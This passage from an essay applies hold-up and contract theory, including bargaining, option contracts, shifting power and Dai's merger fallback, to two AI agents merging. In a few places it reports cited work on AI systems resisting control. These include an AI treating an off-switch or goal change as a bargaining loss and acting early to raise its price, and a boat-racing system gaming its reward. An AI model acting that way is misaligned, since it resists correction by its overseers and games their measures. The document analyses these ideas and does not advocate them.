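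In all these models, the investor can invest only once, before the bargaining. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, let the parties continue to invest until they agree on terms, and found that underinvestment need not occur if the parties are patient enough. Suppose A skips the training today. If B expects A to do it tomorrow, B has little reason to settle today for half of a smaller output. A then bears more of the cost of delaying, so it has a stronger reason to invest at once.

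This could help two agents that have plenty of time and can invest at any point. It would help less if they were racing a third agent, or if A had to finish the training before construction could continue.

### When investing strengthens the counterpart

In the example so far, A's investment leaves both outside options at 40. But an investment between rivals could change what each would get without a deal. Suppose A has to spend 20 and also reveal a method that gave it a lead over B. A's outside option then falls to 30, and B's rises to 50.

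The merged system still produces 120, and the surplus is still 40. An equal split now gives A 30 + 20 = 50 and B 50 + 20 = 70. After subtracting its investment, A nets 30, which is 10 less than if it had stayed out of the merger and 15 less than if it had merged without investing.

| Outcome | Output | A receives | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 80 in total | 40 | 40 | 40 |
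| Merger without the investment | 90 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Investment, original terms kept | 120 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Investment, equal split afterwards | 120 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Investment, B makes a final offer | 120 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Investment shifts power, equal split afterwards | 120 | 50 | 30 | 70 |

The shift in power also raises the return A needs before it will invest. The investment would have to raise output to at least 150, compared with 130 without the shift.

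The political scientist Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, treats ordinary hold-up and shifting power in a single model. A faction that controls a government can spend part of this year's budget on a project that will enlarge next year's. Whoever is in power next year takes the whole budget. Let this year's budget be 1, the project's cost *k* and next year's budget 1 + *r*. The faction's chance of staying in power is *p* without the project and *q* with it. It will pay for the project only if

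*k* ≤ *pr* + (*q* − *p*)(1 + *r*).

If the project has no effect on who holds power, *q* equals *p* and the last term disappears. The faction then compares the cost with its expected share of the return, as in ordinary hold-up. Suppose *k* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6. The faction expects to get 0.3 from a project that costs 0.2, so it invests. But if the project would reduce its chance of staying in power to 0.5, the right-hand side falls to 0.15, and the faction turns the project down even though it would return two and a half times its cost.

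The prospect of renegotiation can also encourage wasteful investment. A faction may fund a wasteful project if it strengthens the faction's hold on power. Similarly, an AI agent could waste resources on improving its outside option, perhaps by preparing an unwanted merger with a third agent, to get better terms from its intended partner.

### War and shifting power

Political scientists study the same problem between states, which have no court above them to enforce their agreements. Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational states would fight over something when war destroys part of it and a peaceful division could leave both better off. One answer is that they may be unable to commit to the division. This can happen when one state is growing stronger, when striking first gives a large advantage, or when the thing they are dividing is itself a source of military power.

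*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that a single mechanism connects these cases. A declining state will stay at peace only if its rival offers it at least as much as it could win by fighting. The rival can promise concessions, but it will have no reason to honour them once it is strong enough to refuse. If power will shift by more than the bargaining surplus, no believable promise is large enough, and the declining state attacks while it is still strong. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake. A sufficiently patient state would then fight now if it expected its rival's chance of victory to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

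In the A and B example, Powell's condition distinguishes a poor bargaining outcome from a problem that bargaining after the investment cannot fix. Before it invests, A can secure 40 by staying out of the merger. After A invests, B will reject any deal that gives B less than its new outside option. If that option is worth 50, A could receive up to 70 and net 50. An equal split would leave A worse off than staying out, but B would still accept some terms that leave A better off, and A might get them if it bargained well. If B's outside option rose above 60, A would net less than 40 even on the best terms B would accept. A would then need a way to bind B in advance for the investment to be worthwhile.

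The size of each step matters too. In Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, two states repeatedly divide territory, and the territory each holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. If small transfers change the odds of victory only slightly, the states never fight, even though each concession invites more demands. One state takes a little territory at a time, and each demand is just small enough for the other to accept.

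War can break out if a state's odds of winning jump, as they might when it gains control of a mountain pass. Powell shows that small jumps may not cause war if fighting always destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits at stake. If war destroys 20% of them, a jump has to be at least 25 percentage points to guarantee a war.

If the comparison holds for AI agents, A has more room to bargain when it can reveal a large dataset in small batches. A single training method may be more like the mountain pass, since B may gain most of the benefit as soon as it understands it. But disclosing in stages would not necessarily get A a good deal. In Fearon's model, the weaker state can lose almost everything through a long series of peaceful concessions if extra territory adds a lot to military strength.

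In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies this work to conflict between AIs and people. Goldstein argues that sudden jumps in AI capabilities would make bargains hard to trust, and that some bargains would themselves shift power. For example, an AI allowed to improve itself, even within limits, would be stronger in any later dispute, while one that accepted an off-switch would be weaker. An agent that reveals its methods to a merger partner faces a similar difficulty until the merger is complete.

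Evidence from human politics supports the mechanism only in part. Powell cites research by Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh on American state legislatures, which found that Democrats were more likely to pass laws that made policy harder to change when they expected to lose control soon. But a few seats can transfer power in a legislature only because strong institutions give the majority special rights. For settings without such institutions, Powell cites Fearon and David Laitin's study of 30 randomly selected civil wars, which linked changes in foreign support to the end of the fighting. Powell leaves open how important shifting power is as a cause of conflict. Nobody has tested the mechanism on a merger between AI agents.

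### When an outside option affects the split

The Nash formula counts each agent's outside option in full, even if the agent would never use it. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) called this naive and favoured a strategic bargaining model in which an outside option affects the deal only if a party would otherwise leave to take it. This outside-option principle performed well in their experiment.

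Suppose A and B take turns making offers and are equally patient. Both want to avoid delay and neither has any other advantage, so they divide the output of 120 about equally. If B threatens to leave for an outside option of 50, A can ignore the threat because B would be giving up about 60. If B's outside option were 70, the threat would be credible, and A would have to give B 70 and keep 50.

Under the principle, A still prefers not to invest. It gets 60 if it invests, which leaves 40 after the cost of the investment, and 45 if it doesn't. But the principle removes the extra loss from the power shift. An equal share of 120 is 60, which is more than either agent's outside option, so moving those options from 40 each to 30 and 50 doesn't change the split.

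Whether the principle or the Nash formula is the better guide depends largely on when an agent can benefit from its alternative. If B has to abandon the talks permanently to merge with a third agent, its threat to do so is empty unless it would gain more from that merger than from a deal with A. If B can use A's secret method while the talks continue, it loses less from a stalemate, so it can hold out for better terms without threatening to leave. The same is true if the talks might collapse by accident, because each agent then has to consider what it would get if they did.

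If B learns a secret that it can use immediately, the Nash calculation applies and A nets only 30. The outside-option principle applies when a third agent makes B an offer that B can accept only by leaving. An agent estimating its exposure would have to treat the two cases separately, even if the secret and the offer were each worth 50 to B.

Watson and Wignall warn that such predictions are very sensitive to when each party may walk out. The principle can also fail if the parties' combined payoff from separating is almost as high as from a deal. Their model then allows many outcomes, some close to what the parties would get by separating. This is less of a worry for A and B after the investment, since they would produce 120 together and only 80 apart.

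### Three objections

Once A has invested, renegotiation only moves output from one agent to the other. The merged system produces 120 whether A receives 70 or 60, so an observer who cared equally about both goals might see no loss. In some cases, renegotiation has no other effect. If the training raised output to 140, A would receive 70 after an equal split and net 50. That is more than the 45 it would get without investing, so A would invest even though it expected B to reopen the terms.

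The waste occurs when an investment is worthwhile but not outstanding. A's training is worth its cost if it raises output above 110, but A will not invest unless output reaches 130. Between those figures, A expects a demand for new terms and so forgoes an investment that could have benefited both agents. If the investment also shifts the outside options to 30 and 50, this range widens to between 110 and 150.

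B stands to gain from A's investment, but paying A in advance would not by itself lead A to invest. Suppose B gives A 10 units before construction begins. If A invests and they later split the surplus equally, both finish with 50. If A keeps the 10 and does not invest, it finishes with 45 + 10 = 55. Watson and Wignall likewise find that an up-front transfer has no effect on the rest of their analysis.

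The payment has to depend on the investment. If B pays half of the compute bill as it falls due, A spends 10 to gain 15, so it goes ahead. This could work well for chips and electricity, which the agents can measure. Paying for an honest effort to share useful data is harder, because A might hand over only the records it values least. B also takes a risk if it pays first, since A might stop work halfway and ask for more.

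When the investment shifts power, B has to compensate A more. In the 30–50 case, A needs at least 15 of its 20 back before investing becomes as attractive as merging without it. B would still gain from giving A that much, because the investment raises B's own return from 45 to 70. But B may not have the resources when A needs them. In Powell's model, rising states want to give their rivals enough to keep the peace, but what they have today is too little and their rivals don't believe promises of more later. An agent that expects most of its gains to come from the merged system could have the same problem.

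The third objection is that both agents will usually invest, so each can threaten the other and the threats cancel out. Suppose B can also spend 20 to add 30 units of output. If both invest, the system produces 150, each receives 75, and each nets 55. Because they are equally exposed, neither can use its position to get a larger share.

Even though they are equally exposed, neither agent has an incentive to invest. If B invests and A does not, they split the output of 120 equally and A nets 60, compared with 55 if A also invests. If B does not invest, A nets 45 by not investing and 40 by investing. A therefore does better by not investing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each ends up with 45 when both could have had 55. For the threats to cancel, the agents must also be exposed at the same time. If A's bill comes a month before B's, B has a month in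 which to reopen the terms.

Mutual dependence helps more when the two investments are useless without each other. Suppose output stays at 90 if only one agent invests and rises to 150 if both do. If one agent invests, the other now nets 55 by investing too and 45 by holding back. But an agent that invests its 20 alone nets only 25, so if either doubts that the other will invest, both may hold back and net 45 each.

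## Long-term contracts as a remedy

A holds back from investing because B can reopen the terms afterwards. The agents could try to prevent this by signing a better contract before A invests. Assuming that they can reliably promise never to renegotiate would assume the problem away. The harder task is to write a contract that leads A to invest even though the agents can later replace it.

In the running example, A and B would each produce 40 units alone. Merged, they would produce 90, or 120 if A first spent 20 on training. The original terms give A 70 units and B 50, but if the agents bargain again and split the surplus equally, A nets 40 by investing and 45 by not investing. A contract has to make up that difference of 5 for A to invest.

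### Fixed shares

The simplest contract writes the agreed shares into the joint system and obliges both agents to complete the merger. A's share is 70/120, or seven-twelfths. B can no longer hold A up, but A still doesn't invest. The training costs A 20 units and adds 30, of which A would keep only 17.5, so A nets 50 with the training and 52.5 without it. Without the training, B receives 37.5, which is less than it could have produced alone, so a careful B would not sign.

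A would need at least two-thirds of the output to recover what it spent on training. At exactly two-thirds, B receives 40, so it gains nothing from the merger unless A pays it in advance. If B could also spend 20 to add 30 units, it would need two-thirds as well, and they can't both receive that share.

The model of commercial AI development in *Fine-tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) has the same weakness. In it, a developer trains a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it to one field. They agree on revenue shares before either invests. In one illustration, the developer gets 80% and brings the system to a performance level of 21. The specialist raises it to 25, and the revenue is also 25, so the developer receives 20 and the specialist 5.

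A specialist's costs and expected revenue determine whether it improves the AI model, sells it unchanged or stays out of the deal. Each company pays its own costs but keeps only part of the revenue, so the shares affect the product's quality. Dividing revenue in proportion to each company's contribution can lead to a worse product than some other division would. Hold-up does not occur in this economic analysis because the companies never renegotiate the shares, so the loss in quality comes entirely from sharing revenue.

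A and B can avoid that loss if B receives a fixed amount instead of a fixed share. Suppose B gets 50 units whatever the merged system produces, and A gets the rest. A then nets 120 − 50 − 20 = 50 by investing and 90 − 50 = 40 by not investing. A keeps all 30 units that the training adds, so it invests.

Edlin and Reichelstein (1995), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, found that contracts with fixed terms can lead one party to invest efficiently even if the parties renegotiate freely later, provided the contract is backed by specific performance or expectation damages. Under specific performance, a court orders a reluctant party to go ahead with the deal. Under expectation damages, that party can withdraw but must compensate the other for its lost gains. Specific performance can sometimes lead both parties to invest efficiently, but expectation damages are poorly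 suited to this.

To enforce a long-term contract between A and B, someone would have to make B either hand over its resources or pay A 30 units in damages, the difference between the 70 A was promised and the 40 it could produce alone. Companies can go to court for this, but two powerful AI agents might have only the machine they are building to enforce the contract, and it cannot distribute resources that B has never transferred.

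A modest cancellation fee wouldn't induce A to invest, though it would be easier to collect. Suppose B owes A 10 units if the merger fails. A's outside option rises to 50 and B's falls to 30. After an equal split of the surplus, A nets 50 by investing and 55 by not investing. The fee adds 10 to A's payoff in both cases, so A still gains 5 by not investing.

### An option to complete the merger

An option contract lets one party choose later whether to complete the deal on fixed terms. Suppose B has to decide on the day construction ends. If B completes the merger, A receives *K* units and B gets the rest. If B declines, each agent goes back to producing 40.

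If A has done the training, completing gives B 120 − *K*, so B completes if *K* is no more than 80. If A has not done it, completing gives B 90 − *K*, so B declines if *K* is more than 50. At *K* = 70, B therefore completes only if A has invested. A nets 50 by investing and 40 by not investing.

More generally, A invests if *K* − 20 is at least 40. Any *K* between 60 and 80 therefore works, with B taking all of the net gain at 60 and A taking all of it at 80.

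Nobody has to prove to a third party that A trained the system properly, because B can inspect the result and A gets its 70 units only if B finds the system worth having. The original shares, which failed when B had to complete the merger, would work in the same way if B were free to refuse. B's five-twelfths is worth 50 units with the training and 37.5 without it, so B would complete only if A had invested.

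Renegotiation does little damage if this is B's last chance to merge. B may threaten to decline unless A accepts 60, but A can ignore the threat because B will prefer 50 to 40 when the deadline arrives. If A has not invested, both agents would rather replace the option with an equal split of the 90 units than walk away. A then gets 45 instead of 40 by not investing, so *K* must be at least 65, and a payment of 70 is still enough.

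In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) studied contracts between a buyer and a seller in which the seller decides whether to deliver, with one payment set for delivery and another for non-delivery. They proved that if a court can verify delivery, such a contract leads to efficient investment and trade, with no special rules about renegotiation. Merging agents might meet the verification condition fairly easily, since a joint system could record whether it had received an agent's resources much more simply than it could measure how well the agent had trained the system.

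### Letting the option lapse

This result depends on the joint system being unavailable after the option expires. If it is still available, the agents can bargain as though they had never signed a contract, and an equal split gives B 60 instead of the 50 it gets by exercising the option. B therefore lets the option lapse. A then nets 40 if it has invested and 45 if it hasn't, so it does not invest.

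Lowering *K* would not fix the contract. B will use the option only if doing so gives it at least 60, so *K* can be at most 60. A would then net at most 40.

Edlin and Hermalin raised this objection to option contracts. Their *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* studies an agent who invests in an asset that is worth more to someone else. The investment may also raise the asset's value to the agent, which strengthens the agent's position in later bargaining. If this effect outweighs the hold-up effect, an option contract achieves the best possible outcome. Otherwise, that outcome is difficult and often impossible to reach. A's training doesn't strengthen its bargaining position, because the training is useless outside the merger. If the training also raised what A could produce alone from 40 to more than 50, A would invest even though B could let the option lapse.

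In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), language models playing sellers invested in every game where the option could not be renegotiated and in none where it could.

A contract could instead give B an option that never expires. Watson and Wignall found that such an option can support the same outcomes as one with a single deadline. It may also support a bad outcome. If A expects B to use the option soon, A will reject any lower offer, and B does best to complete at once. If both expect B to hold out for a new deal, A will settle for 60. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Watson and Wignall show that a contract whose terms change over time, instead of staying at 70 for ever, can rule out the bad outcome.

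Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, uses the fact that more than one outcome is possible. After both parties have invested, one of them sets the terms of trade and the other has a lasting option to accept. The parties keep to these terms if both invested properly, but if one didn't, they switch to a renegotiation that leaves that party worse off. Sometimes one party also has to post a deposit.

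This solution requires each party to act according to what the other did earlier, even when those earlier events no longer affect what either can gain. Evans cites studies in which sunk costs affected the bargains people were willing to make. It is not known whether advanced AI agents would bargain this way. A and B could agree at the start on which outcome to expect, but B would later gain 10 units by persuading A to expect the other one.

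### Investments that benefit the partner

Economists call an investment selfish if it benefits the investor directly, as when a seller finds a cheaper way to make its product. A cooperative investment benefits the partner, as when the seller improves the product for the buyer. Edlin and Reichelstein's encouraging results concern selfish investments. But Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, concluded that a contract is no better than no contract if the investment benefits only the partner and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation.

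Suppose that A's training costs 20 units and improves the merged system only at serving B's goal. The improvement is worth 30 units to B, and no outsider can measure it. Without a contract, A would bargain for half of the 30 and get 15, which does not cover its cost. A contract that obliges both agents to complete the merger on fixed terms would give A none of the 30, so it weakens A's reason to invest. If the agents tossed a coin to decide whether the contract applied, A would gain 7.5 on average, still less than with no contract.

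Cooperative investments, which create value for the other side, are common in industry. In *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect*, Itoh and Morita (2011) give the example of Japanese car-parts suppliers, who design components around the needs of a single manufacturer. The paper cites research by Jeffrey Dyer, who found that an average of 30.6% of these suppliers' capital equipment was of no use to any other customer. Much of the work in an AI merger could also be cooperative, such as when an agent adapts its methods to its counterpart's formats or teaches the joint system skills that mainly serve the counterpart's goal.

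### Who takes the last step

Buzard and Watson (2010), in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Hold Up*, traced some of this pessimism to the assumption in many models that a court carries out the trade. In practice, one of the parties has to deliver or install the goods, and a contract can leave that party a real choice. Buzard and Watson found that the prospects for a good contract depend on whether the party who delivers or installs the goods is also the investor.

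Watson and Wignall illustrate the difference with two businesses. A public-relations firm designs a logo, and its client decides whether to put the logo on its website. The firm and client can set a price at which the client will use a good logo but not a bad one, so the firm has a reason to design a good one. An advertising agency designs a poster for a client and then decides whether to mount it on its own billboard. The agency would receive the same price for mounting a good poster or a bad one, so the price gives it no reason to design a good one.

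A contract can solve the hold-up problem for the logo, even though all the benefit of a better design goes to the client, but it generally can't for the billboard. The agency can expect at most its bargaining share of the value it creates, and it will not invest if the cost is higher than that. A would be in the agency's position if it both trained the system and took the step that completed the merger. It would get half of the added 30 units, or 15, which is less than the cost of 20.

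It would be better for A to invest and for B to make the final transfer. B's decision to transfer would then work like the client's decision to use the logo. If both agents invest, no order of transfers gives both of them this advantage. However, Buzard and Watson also show that good incentives are easier to create when both parties take verifiable steps to complete the trade. This condition could hold in a merger, because both agents have to transfer their resources.

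But if B transfers last, A has to transfer first. A would then risk everything else it owns, in addition to the 20 it has already spent.

### Dai's fallback

Dai's 2009 proposal deals with that risk. A and B program the new system to pursue the compromise only if both transfer their resources. If only A transfers, the system acts exactly as A would, and if only B transfers, it acts exactly as B would. Suppose A hands over its resources and B keeps its own. The system then uses A's resources for A's goal and produces 40 units, the same as A would have produced alone, so A loses nothing by going first.

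The fallback does not refund the 20 units that A spent on training. B can make its demand before either agent transfers anything, when each agent's outside option is still 40. An equal split then still gives A 60, and A nets 40 after subtracting the 20 units. A refund would have to come from resources that B had already given up. The fallback also can't make a method secret again once A has revealed it during construction.

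Dai's fallback makes the transfer safe but leaves the terms open to renegotiation. If B waits until A has transferred, it will face a machine that acts as A would. A would rather accept 60 units than be left with 40, so the machine would accept 60 too.

A stricter program could close that gap. Suppose A transfers first, and the system then gives B one week to join on the original terms. If B doesn't join by then, the system will use A's resources for A's goal and refuse any later merger with B. B gets 50 if it joins and 40 if it doesn't, so it joins. The agents have recreated the option with a final deadline that the system enforces.

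This arrangement would work only if the agents settled the program's terms before A spent the 20 units, and if A could finish and start the system without B's help. Otherwise B could make its demand while the work was incomplete, which is one reason control of the half-built system matters. The program would also have to reject some deals that would serve A's goal. If a technical fault made B miss the deadline, the rejection would leave the two agents 40 units worse off in total. The program is in effect a limited promise not to renegotiate, which B could check by inspecting the code.

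Participants in the 2009 discussion also considered transferring resources gradually and openly. One objected that this does not solve the underlying problem. If the agents can make each small transfer safe, they can use the same method for a single large one. Otherwise, each still risks losing part of what it owns. Some assets, such as privileges granted by third parties, may also be impossible to divide.

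### Paying for the investment itself

In the earlier example, B can also persuade A to invest by agreeing to pay half of the training's 20-unit cost, as long as B pays only if A does the work. Any payment between 5 and 15 units leaves both better off than merging without the training, even if B reopens all the other terms.

For this to work, the training has to be verifiable, meaning that it can be proved to whatever enforces the contract. It isn't enough for both parties to see the training, because B saves 10 units by denying that A did the work, even if it knows A did.

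A log of computing time could show how long A's chips had run, if the enforcer trusted the hardware that produced it, but not whether the computation was useful. A could have run trivial exercises, or trained abilities that it hoped to salvage if the merger failed.

A test of the system's performance comes closer to what B cares about, but A may prepare the system for the test and neglect everything else. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded an AI system for scoring points. The system scored highly by circling the targets and never finished the race.

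Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connect such failures with economic research on jobs that combine several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task, a strong reward for it may draw effort away from the rest, so a weaker reward can be better. For example, schools may prefer to pay teachers a fixed salary because a bonus for test scores would encourage them to neglect teaching creative problem-solving. B would have the same difficulty if it wanted A to reach a certain test score and also contribute its best data.

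An imperfect test can still give A enough incentive to do the training. Suppose a properly trained system passes 90% of the time and an untrained one passes 40% of the time. Training raises the chance of a pass by 50 percentage points, so if B pays 10 for a pass, A's expected payment rises by 5, which is the extra incentive A needs. B pays 9 on average and nets 51, compared with 45 from a merger without the training.

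If the untrained system passed 60% of the time, B would have to offer about 17. That would cost it 15 on average, which is its entire gain from the training. B would agree only if A paid something in advance for the chance to earn the reward.

The table compares these contracts, assuming that the agents split the surplus equally whenever they bargain again.

| Contract | A nets if it invests | A nets if it holds back | Does A invest? |
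|---|---|---|---|
| No binding contract | 40 | 45 | No |
| Seven-twelfths for A, both must complete | 50 | 52.5 | No |
| 50 units for B and the rest for A, both must complete | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| B owes A 10 if the merger fails | 50 | 55 | No |
| Option for B, A receives 70, last chance to merge | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| Same option, but B can let it lapse and bargain afresh | 40 | 45 | No |
| B pays 10 for verified training | 50 | 45 | Yes |

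### Events that nobody foresaw

So far the agents have known from the start what training the system would need. But they might discover halfway through that it needs quite different work, which neither could have described when they signed the contract. Economists have disagreed for decades about how much this matters.

In a survey of the field, Tirole (1999) discussed a tension in models of incomplete contracts. These models commonly assume that people are rational enough to calculate what an investment will earn them years later, but also that they find it too costly, or impossible, to write down what might happen in the meantime.

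In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that people who can forecast their payoffs can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Their procedure of reports, challenges and fines gives people a reason to report those details truthfully.

A version for A and B could work like this:

1. When construction ends, B reports whether A has done valuable work, whatever that work turned out to be. If B says yes, they merge and A receives 70. If B says no, they merge and A receives 45.
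2. A may challenge a "no". B then pays A a fine of 20 and must choose whether to complete the merger with A receiving 65.
3. If B completes, the challenge has succeeded. If B declines, there is no merger, and A pays 40 to an outsider for making a false accusation.

If A's work was valuable, B would complete at 65, because that gives it 55 and its outside option is only 40. After the fine it would have 35, less than the 50 it would have had by telling the truth, so B has no reason to lie. If the work was worthless, completing would give B only 25, so it would decline and A would be left with 20. A therefore has no reason to make a false accusation. A nets 50 by investing and 45 by holding back, so it invests even though the contract never describes the work.

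Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that renegotiation can undermine such a procedure. Suppose that B lies, A challenges, and B declines to complete even though the work was valuable. A owes 40 units to an outsider, and both agents are about to lose the merger. They would rather sign a new contract that cancels the payment and completes the merger. Without the new contract each would have 20, and with it they have 120 to share, so an equal split of the surplus gives each 60. B gains 10 by lying, and A nets 40, the same as with no contract.

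One repair that Maskin and Tirole offer relies on the parties' risk aversion. A party that loses a challenge pays a fine of random size to the other party instead of to an outsider. The parties can design this gamble so that it is worth nothing to the recipient but leaves the payer much worse off. With large enough fines, Maskin and Tirole's result then holds despite renegotiation, even if the parties are only slightly risk-averse. But an agent with a linear goal is not risk-averse, so this repair fails if both agents' goals are linear.

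Maskin and Tirole also question why rational parties could not rule out renegotiation. The parties could register their contract publicly and add a penalty clause. If either later produced evidence of a second contract, it could collect a large sum from the other, and the second contract would be void. Each would then have a reason to reveal any secret deal. The clause would need to cover deals the parties arranged through a middleman. Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is pervasive in practice, but they think theorists have yet to explain why.

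The economists Ilya Segal, Oliver Hart and John Moore defended the view that contracts can be of little use. In Evans's summary of their results, contracts may achieve nothing if many goods could turn out to be the right one to trade and the parties cannot prevent renegotiation. If a thousand kinds of training might prove useful, a contract that names one will almost certainly name the wrong one. Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responds directly to Maskin and Tirole with a model intended to put incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing.

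Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the parties can stop themselves from renegotiating. *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup* (Göller, 2019) describes an earlier result by Joel Watson, who found that contracts can achieve the most when there is no renegotiation, less when the parties may renegotiate before they make their reports, and least when they may renegotiate afterwards. B's successful lie is an example of the last case.

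Advanced AI agents might forecast their payoffs better than people do, which would bring them closer to the parties in Maskin and Tirole's theory. But they would still need a registry and an enforcer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress how much human contracts rely on outside institutions. A worker whose contract covers only moving boxes will still walk around a vase in the way, because courts and customs supply the terms the contract left out. Two rival agents may not share any institution that could fill the gaps in their agreement.

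Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discuss renegotiation between people and the AI systems they design. If the designers later want to change a powerful system's goals, they may need to "buy out" the system by offering it something it values under its existing goals. The original design sets the terms of that bargain, and the system has a reason to act early to increase what they must offer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this argument as speculative. Two merging agents could face a similar problem, since their first contract would determine each agent's bargaining position when they negotiated the next one.

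### Repeated dealing

Companies that trade with each other for years often depend less on formal contracts. They keep informal promises because they would lose future business if they broke them. Economists call this a relational contract. Itoh and Morita mention A. O. Smith, a maker of car frames, which invested for more than 50 years in expensive equipment designed for particular customers such as General Motors. In the Japanese car industry, suppliers recover their design costs through regularly renegotiated prices, and those that do good work get better assignments later.

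Itoh and Morita's own model combines an informal promise with a formal contract. Suppose a firm can sell a box of plain pens anywhere for $10. Printing a customer's logo on them costs $3 and raises their value to that customer to $20, but cuts their resale value to $6. The customer informally promises to pay $13 for the printed pens. Once the firm has printed them, the customer could offer $6 and save $7. A formal contract at $10 reduces the amount the customer could save by breaking the promise to $3, because only the last $3 depends on the customer's good faith.

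The customer gains $7 on each order if it keeps its promise. If the promise is only informal, the customer will keep it only if it values a dollar from the next order at 50 cents or more today. Adding the formal contract lowers this threshold to 30 cents. Itoh and Morita find that simple fixed-price contracts can help even when the investment is purely cooperative, provided the parties expect to deal again and the investment reduces the product's value elsewhere.

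*Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information* (Thomas and Worrall, 2014) studies two parties who repeatedly invest in joint production but cannot enforce an agreement. Either party can seize part of the output, and it can seize more when its partner has invested more. If the parties are indifferent to risk, the best arrangement may initially postpone one party's rewards, which gives that party more to lose by breaking the agreement.

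Such arrangements do little to protect A, because the merger ends the relationship. B gains 10 units by reopening the terms. In a continuing partnership, B would have to weigh that gain against years of lost business with A, but after the merger neither agent exists to do business with the other. Dividing construction into stages would help only until the last stage before the transfer. B might behave well earlier to keep A working, but it would no longer have that reason at the last stage. A would have to expect B to make a demand then, with everything A had already invested in the system at stake.

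B might still keep its word if other agents were watching and the merged system would later need their trust. That would depend on whether those agents would distrust the merged system because of B's conduct, even though the system also serves A's goal.

### Evidence from coal contracts

Coal supply is a closer comparison for a merger than car parts, because building a power plant beside a mine is a single large investment rather than a new one for every model. *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (Joskow, 1987) examined 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. When relationship-specific investments were more important, the parties committed to terms for longer and relied less on repeated bargaining. Joskow considered this strong support for the theory.

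A correlation of this kind could mislead, because companies choose their investments and their contracts together. A utility that expected a long, harmonious relationship might both sign a longer contract and build closer to the mine. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem by studying the 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which made some utilities' investments less specific to their suppliers. Kacker compared how contracts changed for utilities that the amendment affected to different degrees. Lower specificity led to shorter contracts with fixed prices.

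Both studies support the prediction that companies seek longer commitments when they have more to lose from hold-up. They measure the contracts that companies chose, but not how much investment those contracts saved. The coal companies and utilities could also take each other to court, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about agents that would have to enforce a contract themselves.

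## Experiments on hold-up with people and with language-model agents

Economists have studied how much investment a contract preserves by assigning contracts to people in laboratories and counting how many of them invest. Researchers have recently run the same kind of game with language models. People often invest when the theory predicts that they won't, but in the closest comparison so far, the language models never did.

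### How people play

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, built an experiment with 960 participants around a seller's choice of whether to adapt a unit that only one buyer wants. Adapting it costs the seller €8 and raises its value to the buyer from €10 to €22. The €12 increase exceeds the cost, so the investment is worth making. But it is purely cooperative, so the seller gains only if the buyer pays more.

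Each pair of participants played once, under one of several arrangements:

- With no contract, the buyer saw whether the seller had adapted the unit and then named a price, which the seller could accept or reject. The seller invested in 22 of 53 pairs, or 41.5%.
- With a fixed price of €15, the sale went ahead whatever the seller had done. The seller invested in 15 of 64 pairs, or 23.4%.
- With an option, the buyer could either pay €15 or go without the unit. The seller invested in 50 of 55 pairs, or 90.9%.
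- With a renegotiable option, the buyer could pay €15 or let the option lapse and name another price. The seller invested in 43 of 64 pairs, or 67.2%.

If both sides cared only about money, sellers would invest only when the option was final, for the same reasons as A. With a fixed price, the seller would get €15 whether or not it adapted the unit, so it would not adapt it. A buyer who expected this would refuse to sign.

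People did not behave this way. The percentages count all pairs, including those in which someone declined to take part or sign. This may partly explain why the fixed price did worse than no contract. A buyer who signed it would lose €5 if the seller did nothing.

Fairness can explain some of the investment made without a contract, since a seller may adapt the unit in the hope that the buyer will share the gain. But Hoppe and Schmitz argue that fairness can't explain why the renegotiable option raised investment from 41.5% to 67.2%. The usual economic models of fairness, in which people care about the other party's earnings as well as their own, predict the same investment with and without the option, because the buyer is equally free to set the price.

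Their explanation is that the contract itself changes what people consider fair. Oliver Hart and John Moore had proposed in 2008 that contracts act as reference points for what each party feels entitled to. A price of €15 is a natural reference point in this game because it leaves the seller and the buyer with €7 each. A buyer who offers €3 for an adapted unit may seem mean if nobody has mentioned a price, but after both have signed a contract that names €15, the same offer looks like going back on a deal. The seller doesn't need to feel this way, only to expect that the buyer will.

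Promises can also encourage investment. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, studied a game in which a seller could spend 60 Swedish kronor to create 100, and the buyer then proposed how to divide it. In some versions, a buyer could first promise a fair division or a seller could threaten to reject an unfair one. Both promises and threats reduced the hold-up problem. Sellers relied on their own threats as much as on buyers' promises, although the promises were more credible.

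Ellingsen and Johannesson explain this with a model of people who care about fairness and about keeping their word. In the model, fair-mindedness makes a promise to behave fairly more believable but a threat to punish unfairness less believable. This may be because rejecting a low offer can widen the gap between the two sides' payoffs, which gives a seller who dislikes unequal outcomes little reason to carry out the threat. For example, if the buyer offers 55 kronor and the seller accepts, the seller loses 5 and the buyer gains 45, a gap of 50. If the seller rejects the offer, the seller loses 60 and the buyer breaks even, a gap of 60.

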